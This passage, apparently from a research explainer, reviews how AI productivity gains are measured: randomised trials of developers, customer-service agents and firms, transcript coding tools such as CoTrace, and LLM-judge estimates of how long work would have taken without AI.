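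METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the real speed-up. The refusals and withheld tasks do seem to make the estimate too low, but the timing errors could bias it in either direction. Time per task also doesn't measure two other effects that some developers reported: the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, and they now chose different kinds of tasks because of AI (task substitution).

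### How much could the missing tasks matter?

METR released the data, and a blogger used them to check whether AI's effect varies enough for selection to matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) finds a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%.

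So the developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, which makes it more worrying that they chose which ones to submit. The evidence is modest, though. TFD picked the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the gap larger, and it gives no margins of error.

TFD then assumes that half the tasks and developers are missing and that AI helps them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data, which gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD describes this as a rough, deliberately high estimate, but it isn't an upper limit. If AI would have saved 60% on the missing half, the overall saving would be (6 + 60) / 2 = 33%. The data can't rule this out because the developers withheld those tasks from the study.

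### Repairing the design

The simplest fix METR is considering is to pay developers more. Restoring the old rate for 800 two-hour tasks would cost about $160,000 more. It would probably bring back some of the people who refused, but developers could still withhold the tasks that AI does best. METR could make the pay conditional on developers submitting every task on their lists, if it had a way to check the lists.

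METR also suggests short, intensive trials, reasoning that people will accept a few days without AI more readily than several months. Researchers could also watch participants more closely, which would help them time the agents. But a few days is too short to show what people learn from using AI, or whether code they wrote in a hurry causes problems later.

When researchers set fixed tasks, participants can't hold any back. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, used this design with 1,174 adults, who solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. Participants did better with the assistant, and those with less education gained more. All participants then did further work without AI, which lets researchers see whether the gains last. This is hard to test with METR's lists of real tasks.

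With fixed tasks, the researchers' choice of tasks can decide the result. If they used only the three tasks in the example that suit AI best, they would report a saving of 80%. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier study, which found a 56% speed-up, for having programmers build a very basic web server. That task is unlike most software work and resembles a lot of the code that models learn from. Fixed tasks also take developers away from the projects they know, and in METR's first trial, developers' familiarity with their projects was one likely reason AI didn't help. The best compromise may be to draw tasks at random from real projects' task lists, so that neither the researchers nor the participants choose them.

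The remaining fix is to randomise developers instead of tasks. Each developer would use AI for everything or for nothing, and would have less reason to hide particular tasks. But people who won't give up AI for half their work are even less likely to give it up for all of it, and the trial would need far more developers. METR would have to recruit volunteers, while a large employer already has developers on its payroll.

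### When the employer assigns the AI

In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran such a trial on 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that about half of them got an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to fix it. The agents handled 2.56 million chats over four weeks.

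Agents with access to AI identified the problem 8.2% faster, but this saved only about 3 seconds, and whole chats became 1.1% shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change, so whether service appears to have improved depends on which measure a manager uses.

These are the effects of offering the assistant, and agents used its suggestions in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. Dividing the effect on ratings by this share, as in the safety trials where some participants ignored their assignment, suggests that using the assistant raised ratings by about 0.15 points (0.042 / 0.287). This method assumes that access has an effect only through use. Ni and colleagues tested this and found that access had no significant effect on agents who never used the assistant.

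The fifth of agents with the highest earlier ratings did worse with AI. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. Agents often handle two or three chats at once, and when these agents used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer away from that chat and answered more slowly. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of agents, agents would have shifted some of their attention from chats with AI to chats without it, so the AI would have affected both arms of the experiment.

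Even very large trials of individual workers can give imprecise results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. Developers who used GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests the next lines of code, completed 26% more tasks a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, which gives a 95% range of about 6% to 46%. METR's first trial had a slightly narrower interval with 16 developers. The two studies measured different things, but the larger one was imprecise mainly because developers differ enormously and many didn't use the tool. At Microsoft, developers completed no tasks in nearly two-thirds of their weeks.

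Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a developer submits for others to review. Becker and colleagues object to this kind of measure because AI might lead people to split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues reply that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests from developers with Copilot, which is evidence that quality didn't fall. But at Accenture, code from developers with Copilot failed more often when they tried to build it into a working program.

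Employers, too, have limited power to keep workers in a group without AI. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in that group had heard about AI assistants and wanted one. Such trials are easiest to run when a tool is new and few people know about it.

### Changes that one worker can't make

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Over six months, workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without. Among workers who became regular users because they had access, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. They spent no less time in meetings, although people used the assistant most in meetings.

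Dillon and colleagues favor the explanation that people can change how they handle email by themselves but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with the assistant. If a firm gave it to everyone, teams might replace some meetings with AI summaries, and a trial that gives the AI to scattered individuals would not measure this benefit.

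The researchers looked for such an effect by comparing people who had more colleagues with access against people who had fewer, and found no significant difference. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had the assistant on average, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when everyone has it. The trial, which Microsoft ran on its own product, also didn't measure what people did with the hours they saved, so the time savings aren't necessarily productivity gains.

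### Separating the AI from a colleague

If a team's work improves after it gets an AI assistant, the firm may also want to know whether another person would have helped as much. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomised both whether people had AI and whether they worked alone or with a colleague.

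The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 professionals who spent a day in 2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. They worked either alone or in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, with or without an AI based on GPT-4. Experts scored the results without knowing who had used the AI. The table gives the scores in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI.

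| | Without AI | With AI | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Two people | 0.245 | 0.392 | 0.147 |
| Added by the colleague | 0.245 | 0.019 | |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The colleague added 0.245 without AI but almost nothing with it, which suggests that the AI and the colleague supplied much of the same help. Their interaction is 0.392 − 0.373 − 0.245 = −0.226. If we use Shapley values to split the combined improvement of 0.392, the AI gets 0.26 and the colleague 0.13. A trial that compared only people working alone without AI to pairs with AI would have shown the 0.392 improvement, but not how much of it to credit to the AI and how much to the colleague.

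The overlap is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper's standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.17 for the interaction, so the overlap could be due to chance. The AI groups also had an hour's training in how to prompt the assistant, and their solutions were more than twice as long. Graders may have used the length to guess which solutions involved AI, or simply been impressed by longer answers.

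A company looking for new products cares most about its best ideas, so it may have reason to keep the colleague even though the averages also suggest it could do without one. Among people working alone without AI, 5.8% of solutions ranked in the top tenth, compared with 7.7% for one person with AI, 9.5% for two people without it and 15.0% for two people with it. The colleague seems to help more when there is AI, although the difference between one and two people with AI falls just short of statistical significance. Pairs without AI were also better at choosing which of their five initial ideas to develop. They picked the best one about half the time, compared with about 37% for the AI groups.

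Procter & Gamble's workshop was short and used tasks from the company's own business, much as METR proposes for its redesigned trials. It could show what AI and a colleague each add to a day's work, but not whether people with AI would still consult their colleagues after a year. It also had no AI-alone arm, so it could not show what the professionals added.

Ju (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested the effect of replacing a colleague with an AI, rather than adding an AI, by randomly assigning 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an AI produced 50% more ads per worker but fewer per team, because a human pair has two workers. For example, if two people make four ads together, one person with an AI makes three. The AI teams wrote better text, and the human pairs made better images. The AI teams' ads were also more alike, which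 would matter to a client who wanted a varied campaign.

### Randomising whole firms

Randomising teams or firms lets a trial include changes that people have to make together, but it requires more participants. Colleagues' results tend to resemble one another, so ten people in one team provide less information than ten strangers. With m people in each team and a correlation of r between teammates' results, a trial needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as one that randomises individuals. The Microsoft developers whom Cui and colleagues randomised by team worked in groups of about six. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need twice as many developers.

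Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a randomised experiment with 515 startups. The treated firms learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. They found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the other firms.

In the experiment described in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, firms in both groups had AI models and technical training. The treated group also studied examples of reorganised companies, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The baseline is therefore a firm that has AI but hasn't seen those examples, so the near doubling of revenue measures the value of knowing where to use AI and shouldn't be credited to AI itself.

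The firms' gains were also uneven, with the largest increases in revenue among the top tenth. Suppose that 100 firms would each earn $10,000 without the examples, and that with them 90 still earn $10,000 while ten earn $100,000. Average revenue rises to $19,000, or 1.9 times as much, even though nine firms in ten gained nothing. An investor who owns shares in all 100 should care about that average, but the founder of one firm should expect much less than that.

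Even a firm-level trial leaves out the effects on other firms. The treated startups were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and some of those customers may have left a competitor. The startup still gains, but an economist who applied the 1.9 to a whole country would count any customers who switched as new growth.

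## Coding transcripts to see who contributed what

A trial can show that an assistant improves reports by 40 points, but not whether it had the ideas or only typed them up. To find out, researchers can use transcript coding, which means going through the record of a session and labeling who contributed what at each step. This method needs no comparison group, so they can use it on work people have already done.

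### From a transcript to a percentage

The coder first chooses a unit to count, such as conversation turns, edits, ideas, or requirements for the finished work. A codebook defines the labels, such as proposing, deciding, executing and checking, and gives rules for doubtful cases. For example, "yes, go ahead" might count as a decision only if the person had alternatives to choose from. After labelling every unit, the coder gives each label a weight and adds up the points.

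Suppose the consultant's client is a chain of bakeries that wants to open a fourth shop. The consultant asks the assistant for a report on the plan. The assistant suggests comparing sales, rent and staffing, and drafts 1,500 words in favour of the new shop. The consultant knows that the lease on the chain's busiest shop runs out next year, and decides that the report should advise waiting instead. The assistant writes all of the new version, including a summary, and checks the figures.

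| Label | Consultant's steps | AI's steps | Equal weights | Decision-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deciding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Executing | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI's share of the points | | | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

The AI did most of the work under equal weights, but the consultant did under decision-heavy weights. Both weightings are reasonable, because equal weights avoid a judgment about what matters, while decision-heavy weights recognise that the client would have got bad advice without the consultant's decisions. If the other decision-heavy weights stay the same, the result flips when a decision is worth four drafts, and the transcript doesn't show whether it is worth three or six.

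The shares also depend on what the coder counts as one step. If the coder counts the rewritten report as twelve steps, one per paragraph, instead of one, the AI's share under the decision-heavy weights rises from 43% to 68%, even though the work is the same. The Shapley value has a similar weakness, since splitting an AI into several agents raises its share.

The coder can avoid both problems by reporting each label separately. The consultant made the only decision, the AI did all the executing and checking, and each made one proposal. A manager who wants to know whether the consultant is still exercising judgment would learn more from these counts than from either percentage.

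### CoTrace

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a program that codes transcripts automatically and scores the shaping of goals separately from their execution. In CoTrace, a goal is a desired outcome, such as an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, together with its requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. A reviewer must be able to mark each requirement as met or not met, and someone must have stated it as binding, so a suggestion that begins with "maybe" doesn't count.

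The program works in four stages:

1. A language model splits each message into single actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. It also identifies the outcomes the partners are working towards.
2. For each outcome, a model lists the requirements and the actions that created, revised or deleted them.
3. An LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) scores how each action relates to each requirement. An action that directly creates, changes or fulfils the requirement gets 4 or 5 points. An action that only helped to prompt it, which Kim and colleagues call indirect influence, gets 1 to 3.
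4. The program adds up the points for each partner and role.

If I(a → r) is the score of action a for requirement r, the contribution of partner p to that requirement in role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum runs over p's actions in that role. In the bakery report, one requirement is that the report must advise waiting. The consultant's decision created it and gets 5 points for shaping. Suppose the judge gives the assistant's first draft 2 points because reading it reminded the consultant of the lease, and the rewrite 5 points for carrying out the decision. Drafting and rewriting are both execution, so the assistant gets 7 points for executing and none for shaping.

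Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, the models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall goal, but contributed more to the sub-goals and most to individual requirements. They created 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

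The 11–26% may understate how much the models influenced people's goals, because when a draft gives the user an idea, the formula counts the draft as execution. This kind of influence seems to be common. The researchers examined 30 requirements that users had created under the assistant's indirect influence, and 18 were responses to something the assistant had supplied, such as a draft, a plan or background information.

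The AI's share also depends on how people use it. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions. Its share rose to 70% when the simulated user gave vague instructions, and to 51% when the user asked open questions and left the assistant to work out the specifics. So a low AI share in someone's transcripts may be due more to the user giving specific instructions than to the model's tendency to contribute little.

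In another simulation, assistants that could act without explanation created 24.5% of the requirements, while those that had to send a message before each action created 42.9%. Kim and colleagues explain that sending messages gives an assistant more chances to propose things. But CoTrace only counts requirements that someone states, so it doesn't count an agent's decision to use a particular statistical method if the agent never mentions it. In real sessions, agents created only 5–18% of the requirements, and uncounted decisions may account for part of the gap between agents and chatbots.

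Across the simulated sessions, the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

### How well CoTrace's labels hold up

To validate the labels, one of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels. These figures measure how much of CoTrace's output was right, but not how many requirements it missed. The researcher also wasn't independent, and someone who is shown a plausible label may accept it even if they wouldn't have chosen it themselves.

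The researchers then added random errors to the labels, and their main findings held up even with an error rate of 30%. This suggests that careless mistakes don't undermine the findings, but a consistent bias still could, because it wouldn't cancel out. There are signs of such a bias, as six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong partner, for example by crediting the user with requirements that the model had worked out from the user's broad goal.

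Changing the judge can change the result even more. The main judge, GPT-5.2, traced 37% of requirements to something the assistant wrote, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B traced 77%. Larger models agreed with GPT-5.2 more often, but readers should still check which model produced a percentage before comparing it with another study's.

Kim and colleagues also tested how the analysis affects people's view of their own work. Ten people planned a trip with an AI and rated their own and the AI's contributions on a five-point scale, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. On average, their rating of their own share of the execution fell by 1.8 points (the "nearly 2 points" in the paper's summary), while their rating of their own goal-shaping rose by only 0.2. One participant said of the plan, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

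The study had no group that only reread the conversation, and rereading might also have reminded people how much the AI had done. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. The study therefore shows that the analysis can change people's judgments, but not that it makes those judgments more accurate. Another participant objected that the tool overlooked the mental work of choosing among the AI's suggestions.

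### Measuring the finished product instead

A simpler method is to count how much of the finished product came from the AI. Some writing tools mark who wrote or edited each passage, and Agent Trace, a specification from the maker of the code editor Cursor, is meant to record which code in a project came from AI. The AI's share of the text or code shows how much it produced, but doesn't show who made the decisions. In the bakery report, the AI's share is 100% both before and after the consultant reverses the advice.

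Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use information theory to measure how much of a text's content came from the person's input. Their measure depends on how surprising the text is to a language model. If the model gives text y a probability p(y), its information content is I(y) = −log p(y), so unlikely text carries more information. The model then calculates the probability again with the person's input x in view, which usually makes the text less surprising. The human contribution is the share of the surprise that the input removes:

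φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Suppose the bakery report contains 2,000 bits of information, but 1,400 once the model has the consultant's messages as input. The messages account for the other 600 bits, so the human contribution is 600 / 2,000 = 30%.

As expected, the scores fell as the researchers gave models less to work with, from a full text to polish down to a summary, a title or a subject. In real conversations, one request to edit a text scored 92.86% and one for creative writing scored 16.14%. The measure agreed with human annotators in 95.93% of comparisons between two samples. But the annotators were told to define human contribution as the same ratio that the formula calculates, and the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The agreement therefore shows that the formula fits its own definition, but it doesn't show that people ordinarily think of contribution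 this way.

A short instruction can be very valuable but contain little information. If the model was equally likely to recommend opening the shop or waiting, telling it to advise waiting adds one bit, or 0.05% of the report's information. The score also falls when the output gets longer, so a consultant who asks for 3,000 words instead of 1,500 appears to have contributed less. Anything the person pastes in counts as human, even if another AI wrote it. Xie and colleagues warn against equating the measure with creativity, and note that it doesn't capture selecting and editing AI text, which can be a significant creative contribution.

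### Whether two coders would agree

A coding scheme is of little use if two people applying it to the same transcript get different results. The percentage of labels on which they agree can look impressive when one label is very common, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 200 turns by who contributed more, and agree on 170 of them (85%). Each labels 80% of the turns "AI" and 20% "human". If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "AI" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "human" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, so the coders achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. If each had labelled half the turns "AI", the same 85% agreement would have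 given a kappa of 0.70.

The low kappa reflects a real problem. The coders agree that 145 turns are "AI" and 25 are "human", and disagree about the other 30. Of the 40 turns that one coder labels "human", the other agrees on only 25. A study of whether people still make the important decisions would depend on those few human turns, where the labels are least reliable.

High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their labels are right. If the codebook counts every "yes, go ahead" as a decision, two coders could agree perfectly and still greatly overstate how much people decide.

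### Language models as coders

LLM judges can code far more conversations than people could read. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used Anthropic's analysis tool to label 249,834 conversations with its assistant Claude. Of these, 72% were labeled "human leads, AI assists", and 18% fell into the two categories where the AI worked with little or no human input. For making presentations, the share in those two categories was 59%.

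The check on these labels was much smaller. For each feature, the researchers labelled ten conversations by hand, and the model at first matched 56% of their labels. They then improved the instructions until it matched all of them. Because they used the same ten conversations throughout, the final match doesn't show how accurately the model labels new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence, because a model that is right only 74% of the time would achieve it about once in 20 attempts.

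Researchers could correct the total by hand-labelling a fresh sample of conversations. Suppose the sample showed that the model correctly labels 95% of human-led conversations but also labels 40% of the others as human-led. If the true share of human-led conversations is t, the reported share will be 0.95t + 0.40(1 − t). A reported share of 72% would then mean a true share of about 58%.

A label for a whole conversation can also hide who made the detailed choices, since the human may lead the conversation while the AI makes most of the smaller decisions. Shao and colleagues found that most users gave Claude vague, high-level goals, and in Kim and colleagues' simulations, the assistant created most of the requirements when instructions were vague.

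### What the transcript leaves out

The consultant may have learned about the lease in a phone call and spent an evening thinking about it, but the transcript contains only the one sentence that resulted. Shao and colleagues note that users may also edit Claude's text after the session ends, so the study's figures probably overstate how often people use it unchanged. Some of the missing work can also be an AI's, if the consultant got the idea of waiting from another assistant and typed it in as their own.

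People may change what they put in a transcript if they know others will read it. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might take it for laziness. Ye expects workers to avoid logged tools if employers treat the logs as evidence that the workers did less real work. Transcripts from such a workplace would make people look less reliant on AI than they are.

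Even a complete transcript can't show what the person would have done without the AI. The coder credits the assistant with a proposal because it was the first to suggest comparing sales, rent and staffing. But any competent consultant would have thought of that, so the assistant may have saved only a few seconds. Researchers could ask people to write down their ideas before they open the assistant. If the assistant then proposes ten points that end up in the report, and six were already on the consultant's list, at most four are due to the AI. The consultant might have thought of those four later, though, and only a comparison with people working without the AI can show how often that happens.

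As with word counts, a small share of a transcript can account for a large uplift, so shares are a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. Transcripts are more useful for explaining trial results, such as why people using a model did worse than the model alone. Researchers also use them to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

### Published records in mathematics

Some mathematicians now publish a record of the AI's part together with the result. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, and proposes a standard form for these records. Each result is graded for autonomy and significance. The autonomy grade is H if the core mathematics is human, C if both sides contributed something essential, and A if the AI produced the core without essential human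 help. Significance runs from 0 to 4, where 0 is negligible novelty, 2 is publishable research and 4 is a landmark breakthrough.

A "Human-AI Interaction Card" then lists what the people asked and what the AI produced, in order, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. The card for a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry shows three questions and three fully correct answers, and the researchers grade the paper A2. In another paper, on a problem about networks and graded C2, Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some parts.

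With broad grades, no one has to decide how many pages of routine proof equal one key idea, but someone must still judge what is essential. Feng and colleagues don't count posing the question as an essential contribution, although choosing a good question can be a large part of research. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, they grade the result H, even if the research would never have happened without the AI. In that case, if credit were instead based on an experiment that took the AI away, the AI would get credit for the whole result.

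A card for a successful result also leaves out the failures. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of them as right or wrong. Only 13 of those 200 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. A card for one of the 13 could show a single question and a correct answer, but not the work of finding that answer among the wrong ones.

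As of February 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to significance level 3, a major advance. AI has advanced quickly since then. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on ten open problems, all with computer-checked proofs. The same month, three people "assisted by Claude" announced Hadamard matrices, special grids of 1s and −1s, in twelve sizes for which nobody had known one. "Assisted by" could describe an H or a C, and a card would show which. When an agent solves a problem alone, however, there are few exchanges with people for a card to record, so anyone who wants to know how the agent found the proof needs the log of its own work.

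### Why a record doesn't settle accountability

People wrote the final versions of all the papers that Feng and colleagues describe, including the A2 paper. No AI is listed as an author, for the same reason that *Nature* gives. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, but it leaves responsibility for correctness solely with the human authors and reserves credit for people.

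Ye argues that a record of contributions is evidence about accountability but can't settle it. The record may show that a model suggested a claim, but the rules and expectations of the setting determine whether the person was allowed to use it, whether they deserve less credit and who must correct it if it is wrong. Kim and colleagues saw this when two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review other students' conversations with an AI. They broadly agreed on how the students had used the AI, but one gave a student's assignment 0 while the other left the mark at 100.

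In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to find peer reviews that appeared to break a ban on language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that this kind of detection reveals little about which judgments the reviewers had delegated.

Ye suggests that institutions should instead identify the judgments that a person must be able to explain, defend and correct, such as a reviewer's opinion of whether a paper is new. In the bakery report, that judgment is the advice to wait. The client can ask the consultant why the lease matters and what would change the advice. A consultant who has thought the advice through could answer even if the idea came from the assistant, but having the idea first might not help a consultant who never checked the terms of the lease.

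## Estimating how long the work would have taken without AI

A transcript shows roughly how long a session took. A researcher who can also estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI can calculate the time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

If the consultant writes a report in 2.5 hours with the assistant and would have needed 10 hours without it, the speed-up factor is 4 and the time saving is 75%. A speed-up factor of F saves 1 − 1/F of the time, so a saving of 80% is a factor of 5 and a saving of 90% is a factor of 10. Two researchers whose estimates of the percentage saved differ slightly may therefore disagree by a factor of two about the speed-up.

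People can record how long work takes with AI, but they have to guess how long it would have taken without it. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that using an AI agent to help rerun published computing experiments cut the researchers' effort by a factor of four to six. The researchers relied on their memory of similar work to estimate the effort without AI. They warn that they may have overestimated that effort, and that a defensible number would need a controlled study.

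### METR's coding transcripts

In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, METR's Amy Deng (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026.

To measure the time with AI, Deng counted the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. Someone who typed at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 was active in two windows, or 20 minutes. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents in it. The total can be too low or too high. Reading an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds little or nothing to it, while a ten-second message adds ten minutes.

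For the time without AI, one model (GPT-4o) summarised what the agent had done and kept the code changes in full. An LLM judge (GPT-5) then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Deng told the judge to leave out:

- work that the user rejected, or abandoned for a different request
- setting up and managing the agents
- explanations of code that the agent had written in the same session
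- fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer wouldn't have made
- the writing of long design documents, beyond the time needed to reach the design itself

Without these rules, an error-prone agent could appear to save more time than a good one. If an agent introduces a bug and spends several steps removing it, a judge that counted the repair would credit the agent with work that was needed only because of the agent's own mistake.

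The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Deng suspects that running agents in parallel raises the factor, but a sample of seven people is too small to show whether it does.

That person also used Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours on each active day. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of roughly 130 hours of unaided work a day, which nobody would have done by hand. In one session, the person sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes unaided, 196 times as long as the person spent on it. An engineer without AI might have evaluated three or four of the tools and picked one.

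### How good the judge's guesses are

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the unaided time for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated it for eight more from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The judge was typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimate. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of times was 0.83. (Using logarithms means that doubling a short time counts as much as doubling a long one.)

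The judge's estimates can correlate highly with the true times and still give the wrong time-savings factor. If three tasks would take 1, 2 and 4 hours and the judge's estimates are 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, but each factor is twice what it should be. The judge did tend to err in this direction, with longer estimates than the humans' in most of the 34 cases.

Deng gives several likely reasons. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining. It assesses each session separately, so it can count the same work twice when someone restarts in a new session. It also estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. When Deng asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's work, every answer was below the factor calculated from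 their transcripts.

The human estimates were guesses too. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic (2025), whose definition of the factor Deng adopted, tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded both a forecast and the actual time. The developers' forecasts had a log correlation of 0.67 with the actual times. The correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates was 0.46, or 0.48 after it had seen ten examples. Deng notes that 0.83 is higher than any of these, but that figure measures how well a model's estimates match people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Matching those guesses is easier than predicting how long a task will really take.

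Claude had only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so its estimates are better for ranking tasks by length than for adding up hours.

Researchers also check whether rewording the question changes the answer. Anthropic got log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between estimates from different wordings. In *AgentTime* (2026), which tested newer models, replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" moved the estimates by only about 3%. These checks show that the judge is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

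The judge's estimate also depends on who is assumed to be doing the work. Anthropic asked about a professional with the right skills, who may be much faster than the person in the conversation. If a lawyer would need two hours to write a contract and a shopkeeper would need two days, an estimate of two hours understates how much time the shopkeeper saved. The problem is worse for dangerous tasks, because evaluators want to know whether a novice could finish at all, and they can't infer that from an expert's time.

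### Judging finished code instead of transcripts

Companies rarely publish their staff's transcripts, but some publish their code. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applied Deng's approach to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Epoch had three models read 7,524 pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed to produce each without AI. It took the middle estimate for each pull request, divided those hours among the days the contributor had worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

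Epoch doesn't know how many hours anyone worked, so it can't calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it relies on the fact that nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days whose work would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

The 2% is only two of 101 days. The next two quarters, which together cover about 1,000 days, had shares of 0.7% and 1.0%, so the rise since then is better established than the starting figure. However, whether a day exceeds 24 hours depends heavily on which model estimates it. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, with log correlations of at least 0.95, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A day estimated at 12 hours using one model could therefore be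 estimated at 30 hours using another.

Deng's 34 comparisons don't validate Epoch's numbers, because Epoch's judges saw the finished code rather than the sessions that produced it. Epoch also had to use the dates on the code to infer when people did the work. If someone worked on a change for three days and recorded it all on the third, that day's output would look superhuman even without AI.

Finished code also leaves out much of what people use agents for. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey at the software company JetBrains in which technical staff evaluated coding agents. In 89% of these evaluations, the respondent had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning. Epoch's judges would not see any time saved on that work. Even so, Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved,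 because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### From the task to the job

Deng likewise calls the time savings factor a "soft upper bound" on a person's gain in productivity. One reason is that people don't use Claude Code all day. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a time savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings still 4, so the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, an overall factor of 2.5.

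The bound may not hold if AI also helps with the rest of the day's work. For example, if the researcher also used a chatbot for two hours of writing and it sped up the writing by much more than a factor of 4, the overall factor could exceed the 4 for coding. Deng thinks this is unlikely for METR's staff.

The factor of 2.5 applies to the researcher's day after AI arrived. Suppose that before AI the researcher also spent four hours coding and four in meetings. AI would cut the coding to one hour and leave the meetings at four, so that day's work would take five hours instead of eight, a factor of 1.6. The two factors differ, even though the tool and the speed-up are the same, because the new day contains four times as much coding work.

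### Three measures of uplift

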